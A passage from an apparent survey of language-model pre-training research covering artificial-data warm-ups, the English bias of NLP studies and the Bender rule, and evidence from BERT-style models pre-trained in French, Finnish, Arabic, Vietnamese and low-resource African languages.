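In 2021, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether grammar matters by pre-training RoBERTa on sentences with their words in random order, then fine-tuning it on normal sentences. The model lost only a few points on most GLUE tasks, but much more on CoLA, the grammar task. Pre-training on words drawn at random according to their overall frequency worked much worse than pre-training on shuffled real sentences. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training succeeds mostly by learning which words occur together.

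Mostafa Abdou and colleagues qualified this result in 2022. They pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokeniser split them, so pieces of the same word stayed together and in order, which gave the network some information about position. They also tested a wider range of tasks and found several in which word order mattered, often more than fine-tuning could make up for. Still, if a network can do well on most of GLUE after pre-training on scrambled text, a high GLUE score is weak evidence that the network learned grammar in pre-training.

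In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky left human language out of the first stage of training. They trained LSTMs on music, Java code or strings of brackets, then froze everything except the word vectors and trained those on Spanish. All three kinds of data made the networks better at predicting Spanish than random data did. Nested brackets helped no more than paired brackets without nesting, which suggests that the networks had learned to connect distant items rather than anything specific to grammar.

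Yuhuai Wu, Felix Li and Percy Liang estimated in 2022 how much of the benefit of pre-training such artificial data could provide. On six downstream tasks, first training a network to copy a list of symbols without the duplicates gave on average 65% of the benefit of ordinary pre-training. Random weights set to match the statistics of weights pre-trained on artificial data, such as their typical size, gave 39%. Part of the benefit of pre-training therefore comes from well-scaled weights and doesn't depend on knowing a language.

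*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in the opposite direction, from text to images. GPT-2 pre-trained on text was 2.4% more accurate on a standard set of photographs than the same network trained from scratch. The pre-trained network also fitted its training data better when the photographs had random labels, which knowledge of the world could not help it predict.

Recent work uses artificial data as a short warm-up before ordinary text, usually called pre-pretraining. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) compared several artificial languages made of brackets or other symbols. In k-Dyck, every bracket must close inside the pair that surrounds it, as in "([])". In k-Shuffle Dyck the pairs may cross, as in "([)]". A warm-up on either led to better prediction of English than a warm-up of the same length on English, and each token of brackets replaced more than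 one token of ordinary text. The warm-up also improved judgements of grammar, which extra English did not. k-Dyck worked best at only about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 65 million tokens, and too many brackets made the network worse. Some artificial data didn't help at all, so the benefit depends on the kind of data used.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefits of such data persist after fine-tuning, and that transferring only certain layers sometimes works better than transferring the whole network. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which uses formal derivations from logic as the warm-up, notes that much of the earlier work was small in scale. A model trained on trillions of tokens may learn the same things without training on brackets first.

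These results fit together reasonably well if pre-training does several things at once. It leaves the weights well scaled and teaches the network to connect distant items, and training on brackets can do both. Pre-training on text also teaches which words occur together and, with more difficulty, how sentences work. Training on brackets can't teach a network that "dull" is a criticism of a film, or any facts about chemistry.

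### Whether these explanations are specific to English

The mathematics is not specific to English. In Russian, "interesting" can take three forms after "this film was" (*interesny*, *interesnym* or *interesen*), which split the word's probability between them. A linear classifier can give all three forms the same weight, so $B$ need not increase. Tokenisers cause more trouble. If one cuts the decisive word into small pieces, the next token may not be enough to identify the word.

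The theorem by Saunshi and colleagues suggests two reasons why pre-training would work less well for a language with little text. Less text usually means a higher prediction error $\varepsilon$. A collection that consists mainly of encyclopedia articles and religious texts also contains few film reviews, which makes $\gamma$ smaller. If $\varepsilon$ doubles and $\gamma$ halves, the second term of the bound doubles. The bound is too loose to predict actual scores, but both changes would plausibly lower them.

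Hao and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on English datasets, as did Aghajanyan and colleagues. The original structural probe and the control tasks also used English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes later work in which a single linear probe of a multilingual version of BERT recovered syntactic distances in every language tested, so the finding about sentence structure isn't limited to English. A probe's performance also depends on how linguists draw the syntax trees. In most languages tested, BERT and ELMo matched one common annotation scheme better than another.

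Relying on English is most likely to mislead in experiments that pre-train on shuffled text. English uses word order to show who did what: "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Finnish marks much of this with word endings, which survive shuffling, so shuffling removes less of the grammar. A network pre-trained on shuffled Finnish might therefore do well by learning grammar from the endings. Its good score would then not support the conclusion Sinha and colleagues drew for English, that grammar hardly matters.

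*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the bracket-language warm-up directly, repeating it with models of up to 481 million parameters in languages including Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish. It ran each set-up several times and found that the warm-up doesn't always help.

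## Counts of the languages behind the evidence

Six models did most to make pre-training the default: ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Their developers pre-trained all six on English text and tested them almost entirely on English:

| Model | Pre-training text | Its language | Evaluation sets | Their language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | News | English | SQuAD, SNLI, who did what to whom, phrases that refer to the same thing, names, film reviews | English |
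| ULMFiT | Wikipedia | English | Six sets for classifying reviews, news, questions and encyclopedia entries | English |
| GPT | Books | English | 12 sets, including most of GLUE, school exams and story endings | English |
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | English | GLUE, SQuAD, SWAG, names | English |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia, books, news and web pages | English | GLUE, SQuAD, school exams | English |
| T5 | Web pages | English | GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, news summaries | English |
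| | | | Three translation sets | From English into German, French and Romanian |

ELMo's and BERT's developers had access to test data in other languages. Two of ELMo's tests come from OntoNotes, a collection that also has Chinese and Arabic sections. Both teams took their name-finding test from a 2003 competition that had datasets in English and German. But using the data in other languages would have required the expensive step of pre-training a new model for each language.

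An audit like this shows where researchers gathered their evidence. It can't show that pre-training fails in Finnish or Swahili, since a method that nobody has tried in a language may work there perfectly well. But the English results also say less about other languages than their number suggests. The nine GLUE tasks and eight SuperGLUE tasks cover a fair range of tasks, but they are still a sample of one language. (Google released a multilingual BERT soon after the English one, and other groups were soon repeating the recipe in their own languages.)

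### The Bender rule

In the BERT paper's abstract, Devlin and colleagues describe a "language representation model" that improves results on eleven "natural language processing tasks", but they don't mention English. The word first appears where they list their pre-training data.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had been objecting to this habit since 2009. *The #BenderRule*, her 2019 article for The Gradient, starts from the premise that English differs from many other languages in ways that matter to software. English has a long-established standard spelling, and it puts spaces between words, whereas a program for Chinese, Japanese or Thai often has to work out where the words are. English words have few endings and come in a fairly fixed order. English also has enormous amounts of digital text, such as the 3.3 billion words used to pre-train BERT.

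*Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) collects good evidence from earlier research that such differences affect results. Older language models that counted short sequences of words did much worse on languages with many word endings. LSTMs were worse at predicting grammatical agreement in Basque than in English, which has fewer endings and stricter word order. Tokenisers that cut words into pieces do poorly on languages that repeat all or part of a word to change its meaning, such as Indonesian, where *anak* (child) becomes *anak-anak* (children).

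Robert Munro (2015), an NLP researcher, went further and called English an outlier. In his doctoral research, some methods made a significant difference in more typical languages but not in English. But Bender's argument doesn't depend on English being an outlier. Every language has its own peculiarities, so a field that worked only on Finnish would have the same problem.

Bender's next premise is that researchers treat results on English as results on language in general. She says reviewers often regard work on other languages as "language specific" and therefore less important, and mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task. She also disputes that a system is independent of language if nobody has built grammar into it. Researchers keep the designs that score well on English tests, so over the years their systems can become adapted to English without anyone intending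 it. This applies to pre-trained models too. BERT has no hand-written rules of English grammar, but its developers chose its design using English scores.

Leaving a study's language unnamed hides how far the evidence rests on English. Bender wrote in 2011 that the omission gives work a "false veneer of language-independence". Her remedy is to always name the language, even when it is English. In 2019, several researchers independently named this practice the Bender rule.

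Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, checked how often researchers follow the rule. They randomly sampled 420 articles from ACL, the field's main annual conference, ten from each year from 1979 to 2020. In 55% of them, the authors named the language they had studied. Another 13% had no need to, for instance because the work was theoretical. The remaining 32% should have named a language and didn't, compared with 8% at LREC, a conference about language resources. When Ducel and colleagues could work out the missing language from a dataset mentioned in the article, it was always English.

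The share of ACL articles that followed the rule showed no lasting change until 2020, when it rose, possibly because of Bender's article. An article met the standard if it named the language studied even once, so the BERT paper would pass.

### In defence of a shared language

Ruder and colleagues reject one reply to Bender, which is that researchers need to test new methods in a common language to tell whether a better score comes from the method or from the language. They argue that a technique that helps in one setting may not help in another, so they would rather researchers spread their tests over randomly chosen settings than use the same one every time.

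Their point about generality is right, but choosing languages at random would make papers harder to compare. Comparisons in NLP already suffer from too many uncontrolled differences, as Nityasya and colleagues showed for BERT and ELMo, and using a different language in every paper would add another. A shared set of tests in several languages would avoid this, although it costs more to build and run. The need for comparison is therefore a good argument for shared tests but a weak one for limiting them to English.

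Another reply is that studying one language in depth has value. Much of what researchers know about pre-training comes from having many kinds of English data. They could compare dozens of pre-training objectives on the same tasks, build HANS to detect when models relied on shortcuts, and probe BERT for sentence structure using thousands of sentences that linguists had already analysed. Dividing the same effort among 50 languages might have produced a rough score for each language without explaining the scores.

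Bender could accept most of this, since she asks researchers who work on English to say so and not to assume that their results hold for other languages. The argument also applies to studies of those languages. A reviewer who accepts a detailed study of English shouldn't reject one of Korean for covering only one language.

### How much of the research is on English

Bender's article brings together several early counts of conference papers, including those by the NLP researcher Sabrina Mielke, who looked at ACL every four years from 2004 to 2016:

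| Conference | Who counted | English | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | Mielke | 87% | Chinese, 9% |
| ACL 2008 | Mielke | 87% | Chinese, 16% |
| ACL 2008 | Bender | 63% | German and Chinese, 4% |
| EACL 2009 (the European conference) | Bender | 55% | German, 7% |
| ACL 2012 | Mielke | 86% | Chinese, 23% |
| ACL 2015 | Munro | 75% | Chinese, 5% |
| ACL 2016 | Mielke | 90% | Chinese, 13% |

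Mielke and Bender got very different figures for the same conference, ACL 2008, because Mielke calculated a share of papers and Bender a share of studies. Suppose that, of ten papers at a conference, eight are about English, one is about German, and one covers English and four other languages. Nine of the ten papers use English, or 90%. If each language in a paper counts as a separate study, nine of the 14 studies are on English, or 64%.

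Mielke's figures include papers that use English alongside other languages. Her English and Chinese shares for 2012 add up to 109%, so some papers must count towards both. The 90% of ACL papers counted under English in 2016 were therefore not necessarily about English alone. English was already dominant before ELMo and BERT, and its share hardly changed between 2004 and 2016, so the people who developed pre-training were continuing an established practice.

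Ruder and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of papers that test only on English. They read the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, out of 779 accepted, and found that 69.4% were English-only. The share was 100% for sentiment analysis, 92% for summarisation and 90% for dialogue.

Leaving out the 58 papers on translation and multilingual methods, which necessarily involve other languages, raises the English-only share to about 79% of the remaining 403 papers. The share was higher still in the track on interpretability and analysis, which includes probing and aims to explain why models work. There, 16 of 18 papers used only English.

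The habit of using English starts in introductory courses. Ruder and colleagues also asked NLP teachers about the first experiment in their introductory course. Of the 71 who replied, more than three quarters had used English data, although fewer than a quarter were native English speakers. In about two thirds of the classes, most students shared a first language other than English.

### Which other languages get attention

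Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) compare Dutch and Somali in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* to show how unevenly resources are spread among languages other than English. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. Yet Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language data, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

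Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes in this way, using Wikipedia as the measure of unlabelled text and the catalogues as the measure of labelled data. They also ranked the languages by how many papers at each conference mention them. For each class they calculated an average rank (the harmonic mean), where $n$ is the number of languages and $r_i$ is the rank of each:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}\right)^{-1}$$

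| Class | Examples | What they have | Languages | Speakers | Average rank at ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | Almost nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 725 |
| 1 | Bhojpuri, Navajo | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | 372 |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | 157 |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | 63 |
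| 4 | Russian, Korean | A lot of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | 20 |
| 5 | English, Japanese | A lot of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | 3 |

Seven languages in the top seven places would have an average rank of 2.7 by this formula, so class 5 ranks about as high as it could.

In 2018 Ruder expected pre-training to help neglected languages because it needs no labelled data. That is most plausible for classes 1 and 3, which together have 250 languages and about 2.1 billion speakers. The 2,191 languages in class 0 have almost no text to pre-train on, and Joshi and colleagues thought pre-training would leave them even further behind.

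The classification is rough because it counts items and ignores their size and quality. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 and has one of the largest Wikipedias, but a computer program wrote most of its articles.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, asked what determines how much research a language gets. They searched more than 60,000 papers for the names of languages. They then compared two possible predictors of the number of papers on each language, its number of speakers and the economic output of those speakers. To estimate output, they gave each language a share of its country's GDP. The 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, for example, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. (That is too much if Nahuatl speakers are poorer than the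 average Mexican.)

GDP predicted the amount of research on a language better than the number of speakers did. Blasi and colleagues tested their statistical models on languages left out of the fitting, and replacing GDP with the number of speakers lowered the score by more than five standard errors. However, GDP and speaker numbers are closely related, and a correlation can't show that money causes the research. Still, the number of potential users doesn't easily explain some of the gaps. Blasi and colleagues found 25 studies of machine translation from German into English and 33 from English into German. For Bengali, which has over 200 million speakers, they found two studies of translation into English and none of translation from English.

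*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) found that languages within each group also differ widely in how much data and software they have.

Academic rewards don't seem to encourage researchers to study more languages. Blasi and colleagues found that the number of languages in a paper did not help to predict its citations after they allowed for its year, venue and research area.

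Joshi and colleagues and Blasi and colleagues both count mentions of languages, but a paper may mention a language without studying it. Blasi and colleagues also had to filter out languages such as Even, She and Kim, whose names match ordinary words or authors' names. When Ducel and colleagues tried simple name-matching on their ACL sample, 27% of the articles that contained a language name didn't name the language they studied. Counting mentions also misses English when a paper studies it without naming it. The broad ranking is probably reliable, since these errors couldn't plausibly account for a gap as large as the one between Dutch and Somali, but small differences between languages mean little.

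### The position since 2023, and bias in peer review

Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, provide a much more recent count. They collected 15,645 public reviews of 7,906 papers from NLP conferences and review rounds between 2023 and 2025. They then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper's title, abstract and reviews and label the languages:

| Languages studied | Papers | Reviews | Reviews with bias |
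|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 12,125 | 0.4% |
| One other language | 350 | 676 | 14.8% |
| Several named languages | 903 | 1,913 | 4.2% |
| Several languages, not named | 333 | 595 | 0.3% |
| No human language | 168 | 336 | 0.3% |

English-only papers make up 78% of the total. Papers on one other language make up 4%, and half of those are about Chinese.

Gemini's labels matched the researchers' own for 93 of the 100 papers they checked by hand. Its mistakes probably make the English share somewhat too high. Barkhordar and colleagues instructed it to label a paper as English if the paper used known English benchmarks and mentioned no other language. Two of the 100 papers involved no human language, and Gemini labelled both as English. A paper whose only tests on German are in an appendix might also be labelled English, because Gemini didn't have the full text. The difference between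 this 78% and the 69% at ACL 2021 is therefore not good evidence that the field has become more focused on English, but the two figures do suggest no great move away from English.

The last column of the table covers language-of-study bias, Barkhordar and colleagues' term for judging a paper by its choice of language instead of its scientific merit. Whether a reviewer's comment is biased depends on what the paper claims. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to include tests on Japanese. This was unfair because the paper made no claims beyond Korean, but the request would have been reasonable if the paper had claimed that its method worked for any language. The bias can also be favourable, as when a reviewer praises a paper just for studying a language with few resources.

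To build a detector, Barkhordar and colleagues first had at least three NLP experts label each of 529 passages from reviews. The experts found 73 cases of negative bias and 17 of positive bias. The researchers then tested six language models on these passages. Gemini did best, matching the final human label on 94% of them, and the researchers ran it on all the reviews.

The 14.8% in the table includes favourable bias. The figures for negative bias alone are 10.5% for papers on one language other than English and 0.35% for English papers, still a ratio of about 30 to 1. Most of the estimates for individual languages are too uncertain to compare, since only Chinese has more than 50 reviews.

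About 62% of the negative cases the experts found were demands for results in more languages than the authors had claimed to cover. In another 16%, the reviewer played down the paper's importance, often on the grounds that too few people were interested in the language. Reviewers also asked authors to justify their choice of language ("Why restricting it to Sanskrit?") or to add English. Bender described these reactions in 2019.

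Part of the gap follows from the definition of bias. Many papers that test only English present their method as general, so a reviewer who asks for other languages is making a fair criticism, which doesn't count as bias. Reviewers of a paper on Greek are also more likely to comment on the language, which gives them more chances to say something unfair. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the experts compared individual remarks with what the papers claimed and judged the remarks unfair.

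The detector flagged only 45 of the 12,125 reviews of papers on English, so even a few dozen false alarms would greatly change that rate. They would hardly affect the conclusion, since the true English rate would then be even lower. False alarms are a bigger concern among the 676 reviews of papers on one other language, where the difficult borderline remarks are likely to be.

Most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so if biased reviews lead to rejection, the worst cases are missing and the true rate of bias is higher. Barkhordar and colleagues didn't measure whether biased reviewers gave lower scores, so it is unclear how many papers on other languages have gone unpublished because of biased reviews.

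## Repeating the recipe in one language at a time

Two months after BERT appeared, researchers had begun to repeat the English experiments in other languages, using the same method. Some of these studies compare the same task model with and without pre-training, but many only compare one pre-trained model with another.

### One parser in ten languages

The first broad test came from Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018), in *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*. Constituency parsing means dividing a sentence into nested phrases. In "the old dog chased a cat", a parser should mark "the old dog" as one phrase and "chased a cat" as another. The team had a Transformer parser that learned each language only from sentences analysed by hand. They put BERT underneath it, fine-tuned the whole network and compared F1 scores:

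| Language | Labelled training sentences | Without pre-training | With BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 5,000 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 4.4 |
| French | 14,759 | 84.1 | 87.4 | 3.4 |
| Polish | 6,578 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 2.7 |
| Hebrew | 5,000 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 2.6 |
| German | 40,472 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 2.5 |
| Arabic | 15,762 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 2.4 |
| Hungarian | 8,146 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| Korean | 23,010 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 2.2 |
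| Basque | 7,577 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 1.9 |
| English | 39,831 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 1.4 |

All the scores in the fourth column come from the version of BERT that Google had pre-trained on 104 languages together, since Google had released single-language versions only for English and Chinese. Pre-training helped in all ten languages, by 2.6 points on average. (The averages in the paper, 88.3 and 91.4, are further apart because the first leaves out English.)

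English gained the fewest points, but it started from the second-highest score. It closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, in the middle of a range from 16% for Arabic and Korean to 42% for Polish. English doesn't look unusually well suited to pre-training on this task.

Chinese was the eleventh language. The parser scored 91.8 with the Chinese BERT, while the best earlier system scored 87.3. The earlier system was a different parser, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference.

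Kitaev and colleagues compared different kinds of pre-training only on English. The parser scored 93.6 without pre-training, 93.7 with ordinary word vectors, 95.2 with ELMo and 95.7 with the larger English BERT. They also tried the Chinese BERT on English, which it could represent because its vocabulary includes the English letters. With it, the parser scored 93.6, the same as without pre-training.

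That last result is evidence that not just any large pre-trained network would have raised the scores. A parser built on a BERT with random weights did not train properly. Pre-training on Chinese made the large network usable, but it outperformed the smaller parser only when the pre-training text included plenty of English.

### French

A year later, the 104-language BERT was still the only BERT available for most languages. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019) described BERT models for languages other than English as "extremely scarce". Two French groups independently published models within weeks of each other.

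The first such paper was *CamemBERT*, in which Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) set out to "reproduce and validate" results known only from English. They pre-trained a masked language model the size of BERT's smaller version on 138 GB of French web pages, following RoBERTa's design, and tested it on tagging parts of speech, parsing sentences, recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

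The best evidence for CamemBERT, a French model, comes from adding its frozen vectors to an existing LSTM parser. The parser's scores rose by between 2.5 and 4.3 points on four collections of French sentences, with the largest gain on transcribed speech. F1 for recognising names rose from 85.6, the score of the best earlier French system, to 89.6. On inference, CamemBERT got 82.5% right, and the best multilingual model of comparable size got 80.2%. In labelling parts of speech, however, CamemBERT came a fraction of a point behind an earlier system on two of the four collections.

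Le, Vial and colleagues (2019), in *FlauBERT*, wrote that pre-training had become "a de facto standard in NLP" but that its benefits had been "mostly demonstrated for English". They pre-trained on 71 GB of French from 24 sources, including books, subtitles, patents and the newspaper Le Monde, and compared several models:

| Task | No pre-trained network | Multilingual BERT | CamemBERT | FlauBERT |
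|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 83.9 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Telling apart the senses of verbs | 34.9 | 44.9 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| Telling apart the senses of nouns | 45.7 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 66.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

The first row uses Kitaev and colleagues' parser. Le and colleagues reproduced the earlier French scores to within about 0.2 points, both without pre-training and with multilingual BERT. They also found that ordinary word vectors did not improve this parser's scores (83.6 with them, 83.9 without), as Kitaev's team had found in English. So in both languages the gain came from transferring a whole network.

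### Finnish, Arabic and Vietnamese

French is fairly close to English in vocabulary and sentence structure. Finnish is a harder test because a single word can take thousands of forms.

Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual is not enough*, collected 13.5 billion tokens of Finnish news, online discussion and web pages. They removed duplicates, machine translations and anything that didn't look like proper Finnish, which left 3.3 billion. On this they pre-trained FinBERT, a Finnish version of the smaller BERT:

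| Test | Best earlier system | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Turku Dependency Treebank | 97.3 | 98.2 |
| Parts of speech, FinnTreeBank | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Parsing, Turku Dependency Treebank | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| Parsing, FinnTreeBank | 88.5 | 92.2 |
| Names in technology news | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| Names in Wikipedia | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The best earlier parser already used ELMo vectors pre-trained on Finnish, so the parsing rows compare a newer kind of pre-training with an older one. The best earlier system for finding names used hand-written rules. Multilingual BERT did worse than the earlier systems in every row except names in technology news, so anyone who had tried only that model might have concluded that the recipe didn't work well in Finnish.

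FinBERT also reduced the number of labelled examples needed, as ULMFiT had in English. Virtanen and colleagues tested models on sorting messages from a Finnish discussion site into ten topics. With 1,000 labelled messages, FinBERT got 75.7% right. fastText, a simple classifier that started from pre-trained word vectors, got 74.7% right with 100,000. The difference was smaller on news articles, where FinBERT with 1,000 labels (88.0%) roughly matched fastText with 32,000 (88.4%). Part of FinBERT's advantage on the discussion site probably came from its pre-training text, which included informal Finnish, whereas the word vectors came from Wikipedia.

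Arabic attaches short words such as "the" to the word that follows, so that *kitab* (book) becomes *alkitab* (the book). An ordinary tokeniser may store the two forms separately. In *AraBERT*, Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020) pre-trained two BERT models on 24 GB of text, mostly news, one in the usual way and the other after splitting off prefixes and suffixes. They wrote that the cost of pre-training had restricted such models to "English mainly and a handful of other languages".

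| Test | Best earlier system | AraBERT, ordinary tokens | AraBERT, prefixes and suffixes split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Tweets, standard and Egyptian Arabic | 86.5 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Tweets, Levantine Arabic | 52.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Tweets, Jordanian Arabic | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| Book reviews | 87.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Names | 81.7 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| Reading comprehension, exact match | 34.2 | 30.1 | 30.6 |
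| Reading comprehension, F1 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 62.7 |

AraBERT scored below the previous records on book reviews and on exact match. Multilingual BERT had set the exact-match record, and an Arabic model built like ULMFiT had set the first three records in the table, so the table again largely compares kinds of pre-training. Splitting off prefixes and suffixes helped on most of the tests but lowered the score for recognising names by 2.3 points, so adapting the recipe to Arabic was not a clear improvement.

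Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but puts spaces between syllables instead of words. "Researcher" is *nghiên cứu viên*, one word with two spaces. Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *PhoBERT*, wrote that BERT's success had "largely been limited to the English language". They ran 20 GB of Vietnamese through a program that joins syllables into words, then pre-trained on the result. A standard parser's score rose from 75.0 to 78.8 when PhoBERT's vectors replaced its word vectors, and F1 on names rose from 91.3 to 94.7. Nguyen and Nguyen didn't train a version without the joining step, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

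### How much text a language needs

Martin and colleagues tested how much the amount of text matters by pre-training CamemBERT again on samples of 4 GB. Here are the averages on their development sets:

| Pre-training text | Parts of speech | Parsing | Names | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 138 GB | 97.8 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 81.6 |
| Web pages, 4 GB | 97.7 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 81.9 |
| Web pages filtered for quality, 4 GB | 97.7 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 82.1 |
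| Wikipedia, 4 GB | 97.5 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 78.3 |

Using 34 times as much text made a noticeable difference only on names, possibly because a bigger collection mentions more of them. The 0.3-point difference on inference is too small to interpret, since the team pre-trained each model only once. In English, T5 had also done about as well with far less text.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. A model trained on 4 GB of web pages beat one trained on 4 GB of Wikipedia on every task. The differences were largest on inference, whose sentences come from many genres, and on parsing transcribed speech (82.0 against 79.6). Wikipedia articles share much the same style, so if a model is trained only on them, its training text includes little conversation or opinion. A model trained on web pages filtered to favour text resembling Wikipedia did as well as the one trained on unfiltered pages,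 which suggests that the web's range of subjects and genres helped, rather than its untidiness.

This experiment may understate the value of more text, because all the models were of BERT's smaller size and a larger network could make better use of 138 GB. As with T5, every model had the same amount of training (about 400 passes through the 4 GB samples), so using a smaller collection saved no computing. Still, the web collection that Martin and colleagues used had at least 4 GB in 38 of its 166 languages, so the result made the recipe look practical for dozens of languages.

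Micheli and d'Hoffschmidt (2020), in *On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models*, tested pre-training with even less text. They pre-trained small French models on varying amounts and fine-tuned them to answer questions about a passage. The models did well with as little as 100 MB of pre-training text.

Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021), in *Small Data?*, worked with less than that per language in several cases. Their model, AfriBERTa, is not monolingual. They pooled 0.94 GB of text in 11 African languages, mostly from BBC News, and tested the result on finding names. For comparison, they used published scores for an LSTM-based network without a pre-trained language model:

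| Language | Its pre-training text | LSTM-based network | AfriBERTa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 213 MB | 52.9 | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| Swahili | 185 MB | 79.3 | 88.0 | 8.7 |
| Hausa | 150 MB | 83.7 | 90.2 | 6.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 48 MB | 66.4 | 85.7 | 19.3 |
| Igbo | 42 MB | 78.5 | 87.4 | 8.9 |
| Yoruba | 27 MB | 67.1 | 81.3 | 14.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 26 MB, mixed with Kirundi | 64.6 | 73.8 | 9.2 |
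| Luganda | none | 74.3 | 78.9 | 4.5 |
| Luo | none | 66.4 | 70.2 | 3.8 |
| Wolof | none | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The two networks differ in design, so the gains aren't due to pre-training alone. The last three rows give a rough idea of how much to discount. AfriBERTa's pre-training included no text in those languages, and its average gain there was 3.2 points, compared with 12.5 in the other seven. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on having some text in the language, even as little as 26 MB. But Yoruba's 27 MB was combined with more than 900 MB in other languages, and a model pre-trained on the Yoruba alone might have done much worse.

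In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained models for 350 languages, each on text in a single language. They used samples of 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB where a language had enough text, and adjusted these sizes because some scripts need more bytes than others for the same content. Khmer needs almost four times as many as English. In English, 5 MB is about a million tokens. The models are causal, like GPT, and have at most 125 million parameters.

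Their baseline was a bigram model, which simply counts how often each token follows another. Both kinds of model learned from the same text and then predicted the second half of test sentences given the first half. The loss is the total over that half-sentence, so differences between tokenisers don't distort it:

| Most text used per language | Languages | Bigram loss | Goldfish loss | Reduction |
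|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 112.3 | 76.9 | 32% |
| 100 MB | 22 | 132.6 | 102.7 | 23% |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 148.3 | 130.5 | 12% |

(The paper labels these figures perplexities, but they must be losses, going by its own formula.)

The neural models predicted text better than the bigram models in all 202 languages where Chang and colleagues could compare them, but better prediction doesn't guarantee a useful model. Asked to continue "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 MB kept repeating "of the most". The 1 GB model wrote a grammatical sentence but falsely claimed that goldfish live in the sea. Across 74 languages, the models picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored close to chance on reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, as did multilingual models of similar size.

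The amount of text needed before pre-training helps varies with the model and the task. A few gigabytes of varied text seem to be enough for a model of BERT's size on ordinary tasks, and 100 MB can be enough for a smaller one. Tens of megabytes can help with names if the rest of the text comes from related languages. None of these studies fine-tuned the same network with and without pre-training for a language with only 5 MB, so the gain in prediction is the only evidence at that size. Virtanen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no attempt to find the minimum. The Goldfish models would be a good starting point for one, because they already cover hundreds of languages at matching sizes.

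### Models and text collections since 2025

Newer collections offer large amounts of text in many more languages. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 in 2025, with about 20 TB of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They chose its cleaning rules by training separate models in nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Thai. The same year, the European HPLT project published a collection of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, along with 57 monolingual models trained on it.

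Bigger collections don't automatically help the smallest languages. Chang and colleagues' training set has more text than FineWeb2 for 106 of the languages both include, partly because they looked for sources in particular languages. Web collections depend on programs that identify a page's language, and these are unreliable for languages with little text.

Researchers also continue to replace the first generation of models. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) introduced successors to FinBERT that match or beat existing multilingual models. The new models also handle Swedish and English, because people in Finland often mix the three languages. *BamiBERT* (2026) presents a Vietnamese model that was pre-trained on 129 GB of text, over six times as much as PhoBERT used, and that skips the step of joining syllables into words. The paper still describes the choice of Vietnamese models as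 "comparatively limited" next to English.

Developers now mostly compare pre-trained models with each other. That is a sensible way to find the best model, but it adds little evidence on whether pre-training itself improves results in a given language. The older comparisons are still the most useful for that question.

### How representative the successes are

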